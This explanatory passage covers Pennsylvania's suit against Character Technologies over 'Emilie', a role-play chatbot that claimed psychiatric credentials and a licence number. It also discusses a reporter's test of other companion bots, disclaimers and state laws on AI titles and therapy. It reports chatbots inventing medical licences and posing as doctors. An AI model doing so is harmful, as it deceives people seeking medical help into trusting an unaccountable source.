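### What "Emilie" told the investigator

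The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes an investigator's conversation with a chatbot character named Emilie. The investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and picked Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could judge if medication might help, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

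The chatbot also claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice, and registration in the UK. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed a licence there too and gave a number that is not a valid Pennsylvania medical licence number.

The state's case is about the credentials the chatbot claimed. Nothing in the complaint suggests that its advice was bad, and a man with those symptoms probably should be assessed for depression. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act bans anyone but a medical doctor from practising medicine, purporting to practise it, or claiming authority to practise it, whether through a title such as "physician" or in some other way. The board doesn't have to show that anyone came to harm. Cooley (2026), a law firm, concludes that a title or a claimed credential may be enough to break this law, even if the chatbot provides no real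 care.

By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times. This figure doesn't show how many users there were, or how many of them believed Emilie was a psychiatrist.

The complaint asks the court to order the company to stop, and does not ask for damages or a fine. Pennsylvania Governor Shapiro's office said it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. The act requires the court to issue an order if it finds unlawful practice.

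No ruling seems to have followed by early December 2026, and the platform is being sold. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names the buyer as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, with a bid worth over $32 million. State regulators are opposing the deal ahead of a December hearing, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). US bankruptcy law generally lets a state continue a suit to stop unlawful conduct, so the filing alone shouldn't end the case. But an order against Character Technologies may achieve little if another company runs the platform, and the state might have to pursue the buyer too.

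### Fiction, users and free speech

Character.AI declined to discuss the lawsuit, but told NPR that its characters are fictional, created by users, and intended for entertainment and role-play (Michigan Public's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026)). It also said that every chat has prominent notices that the character is not a real person and that everything it says is fiction. Other notices tell users not to rely on characters for professional advice.

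A user may have written Emilie's name and description, but the company's model generated the replies, and it can make up a licence number that nobody wrote into the character. This weakens the argument that users create the characters. Kindroid, a similar service, explained in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) that when a user asks a character set up as a physician for its licence number, the model produces something plausible that fits the role, as it would make up a patient history.

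White, a reporter at Spotlight PA, repeated the state's test on other services. Chatbots on five companion and role-play sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim a licence in the same test, so companies can evidently prevent such claims, at least when users ask in an ordinary way.

Some of these conversations were more deceptive than others. Replika's chatbot at first said it couldn't give medical advice, and it produced a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. Someone who has just typed that instruction is unlikely to be fooled by the result. But Emilie and Talkie's "Dr. Jenna" were ready-made. Dr. Jenna, whose licence number was "12345", had more than 37,000 "connectors", and Emilie appeared in a search for "psychiatry", which a person looking for help might type.

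Character Technologies may also invoke free speech, as it did in a Florida case. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide. Her suit alleged, among other things, that the company had programmed its chatbots to pass as "a licensed psychotherapist" (Claims Journal, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit*, 2025). The company argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims.

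In May 2025, the judge accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech (Moen, 2026, *ai chatbot lawsuits*). FIRE, a free-speech group, called her analysis cursory and urged her to allow an immediate appeal. The parties settled instead, and the case ended in October 2026 with that question undecided.

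Even if chatbot output is speech, Pennsylvania's claim is narrower than Garcia's. States routinely punish people who falsely tell patients that they are licensed doctors. An actor can make the same claim on stage, though, because the audience knows it is a play. The dispute over Emilie may therefore depend on whether users took the conversation for a game or a consultation, and the words "You are her patient" are consistent with either.

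### What a licence claim adds

A white coat only suggests medical training, while claiming a licence means stating as fact that an outside medical board has checked the holder's education and can suspend or remove the licence for bad practice.

The claim therefore gives people grounds for both kinds of trust. Passing the board's checks is evidence of competence, and the threat of discipline gives a doctor a reason to be careful even with a patient she doesn't like. Patients seem to care about this accountability, which was one reason the Norwegian men with prostate cancer wanted a doctor to make the final decision and Chinese participants were less willing to follow a doctor's digital double. A chatbot that falsely claims a licence appears to offer the accountability these people found missing in a machine.

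When a person claims to hold a medical licence, the claim is good evidence because few impostors dare to make it. Suppose a woman thinks her adviser is equally likely to be a real doctor or an impostor, and that a real doctor is 50 times as likely as an impostor to give a licence number. If her adviser gives one, the odds that he is a doctor rise to 50 to 1, or 98%. But if a role-play chatbot gives a number to anyone who asks, the number is no evidence, and her confidence should stay at 50%.

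She could look the number up in the state's register, which makes it easier to check than a white coat or a kind manner. Few people would probably do this, since most participants in Degachi's coffee experiment didn't open sources that were one click away.

It is uncertain how much a false licence raises trust in practice. Landrum's "AI nurse" title added no trust compared with ChatGPT, but her participants knew that the nurse was an AI. They trusted her licensed human nurse more, and that difference is a better guide to how much trust a chatbot might gain by successfully posing as a nurse, though some of it presumably came from the nurse being human rather than licensed. Users who only half believe a character would also trust it less.

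### Laws against the title and laws against the therapy

California already banned unlicensed people from using terms and letters that imply a health-care licence. AB 489, in force since January 2026, makes that ban enforceable against companies that develop or deploy AI, and covers both their advertising and what the system tells users. It also bans wording that implies a licensed human is providing the advice. The state's licensing boards enforce the law and can seek court orders, and each use of a banned term is a separate violation.

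Delaware has gone further with a new law that, according to Cooley, bans any "nonhuman entity" from using titles such as "doctor" or "registered nurse". An assistant that is open about being an AI could therefore break the law by calling itself a nurse. The law also bars nonhuman entities from holding a medical licence or practising medicine.

Other states restrict AI therapy itself as well as the use of professional titles. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. In Illinois, only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They can use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but can't let it conduct the therapy. The state's professional regulator can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada bans companies from offering AI programmed to provide professional mental health care, and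 from claiming that their AI can provide it.

The table shows how these laws would probably apply to Emilie's claim, and to similar advice from a chatbot without a title.

| Law | False licence claim | Same advice, no title |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act | Banned, the state argues | Banned only if it counts as practising medicine |
| California's AB 489 | Banned | Allowed |
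| Delaware's law | Banned | Banned only if it counts as practising medicine |
| Illinois's therapy law | Banned if the chatbot offers therapy | Banned if it is therapy; advice about chest pain is outside the law |

When Pennsylvania sued, it had no law specifically about such chatbots (Spotlight PA, 2026), so the board relied on a general ban on unlicensed practice. Medical boards and state attorneys general usually enforce such bans, according to Health Law Advisor. Cooley's June 2026 review names California and Illinois among the states that regulate AI directly, but cites no case brought under their laws or Delaware's. It also describes the Kentucky attorney general's suit against Character Technologies, which concerns harm to children.

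A specific law would still make cases like Pennsylvania's easier. The Medical Practice Act covers what a "person" may do, so the state has to argue that the company practised medicine by letting a character pose as a doctor. AB 489 names the developer and the deployer, which leaves less room for the defence that a user created the character. Such laws may not last, however. A presidential order of December 2025 doesn't cancel any state law by itself, but it directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

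### Whether disclaimers protect anyone

Cooley doubts that disclaimers will protect companies legally, and warns that a disclaimer may serve as evidence that a company knew the law. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told White she isn't convinced that disclaimers get through to users.

The experiments support some of this doubt. Zhou and colleagues found lower trust with structured risk information, which suggests that people respond to warnings with more content, but their comparison doesn't show whether a standard disclaimer is better than no disclaimer. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the advice to consult a professional may have made participants more cautious about both doses of labetalol, but it didn't show them which dose was wrong.

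One would expect this from a notice that never changes. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user follows 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. A disclaimer then makes her more cautious, and she follows only 60% of each.

| | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the disclaimer | 64 | 16 |
| With the disclaimer | 48 | 12 |

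She avoids four wrong answers but loses sixteen right ones. This could still be worthwhile if the wrong answers are dangerous and the right ones are minor tips. If only 20 of the 100 answers were right, she would avoid sixteen wrong answers and lose four right ones, so a blanket warning is most useful on the least reliable services.

Where the warning appears also matters. White found that many of the sites, including Character.AI, had prominent labels, while others put their disclaimers in the terms of service that users see when they join. Few people read those terms, and fewer would remember them months later when they ask about a symptom.

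A character like Emilie can undermine even a prominent label that says everything is fiction. A user who wonders whether this includes the psychiatrist can easily ask, and the character then assures her that it is licensed. This false assurance responds directly to her doubt, unlike the label, which is the same in every chat.

It would probably help more if the chatbot dropped the role when asked about its credentials and replied that it is an AI with no licence. Users would then get the correction when they wanted it, and people who enjoy medical role-play would lose very little. Cooley similarly advises companies to build limits into the model instead of relying on disclaimers alone. A bill that Pennsylvania's Senate passed in March 2026 would require frequent reminders that a chatbot is not a person. Such reminders would contradict a licence claim only for users who realise that software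 can't hold a medical licence. The state's House had not voted on the bill by June.

### The same advice without the licence

Banning false credentials seems clearly worthwhile. Invented licence numbers have no medical value, and the behaviour of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in White's test suggests that chatbots can practically comply. Delaware's broader ban on titles has a possible drawback, because a well-tested "AI nurse" might reach some people who are sceptical of medicine. But Landrum's evidence for that is tentative, and a good assistant can presumably do without the title.

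The larger problem is the trust that would remain after a ban on medical titles. In the experiment by Shekar and colleagues, trust in low-accuracy AI answers was high even when they were labelled "AI", and the "doctor" label had no detectable effect on it. A claimed licence might have a stronger effect than a label in an experiment, but most of the trust in those answers seems to have come from the text itself, which a ban would not change.

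Chatbots that don't claim a licence also make serious mistakes. ChatGPT Health, for example, advised a wheezing asthma patient to wait. In a May 2026 study co-authored by Kraschnewski, physicians considered common language models' diagnoses accurate about 76% of the time. A company could comply with AB 489 and still offer a model that nobody has tested on patients, unless device regulation or another law applied.

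Bans on AI therapy cover the advice itself, but they don't separate good advice from bad. A chatbot that had reduced depression in careful trials would be as illegal in Illinois as Emilie if it provided therapy by itself. Such a ban makes sense if most therapy chatbots are untested and users can't tell which ones have been tested. It does more harm as evidence that some chatbots work improves, especially to people who can't get a human therapist.

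Utah has tried a different approach by signing an agreement with ElizaChat, a mental health chat app, under a state law that gives companies some regulatory flexibility if they operate on agreed terms. A state could use such terms to require things that a ban on titles doesn't, such as a trial with the app's intended users and a public count of its dangerous answers.
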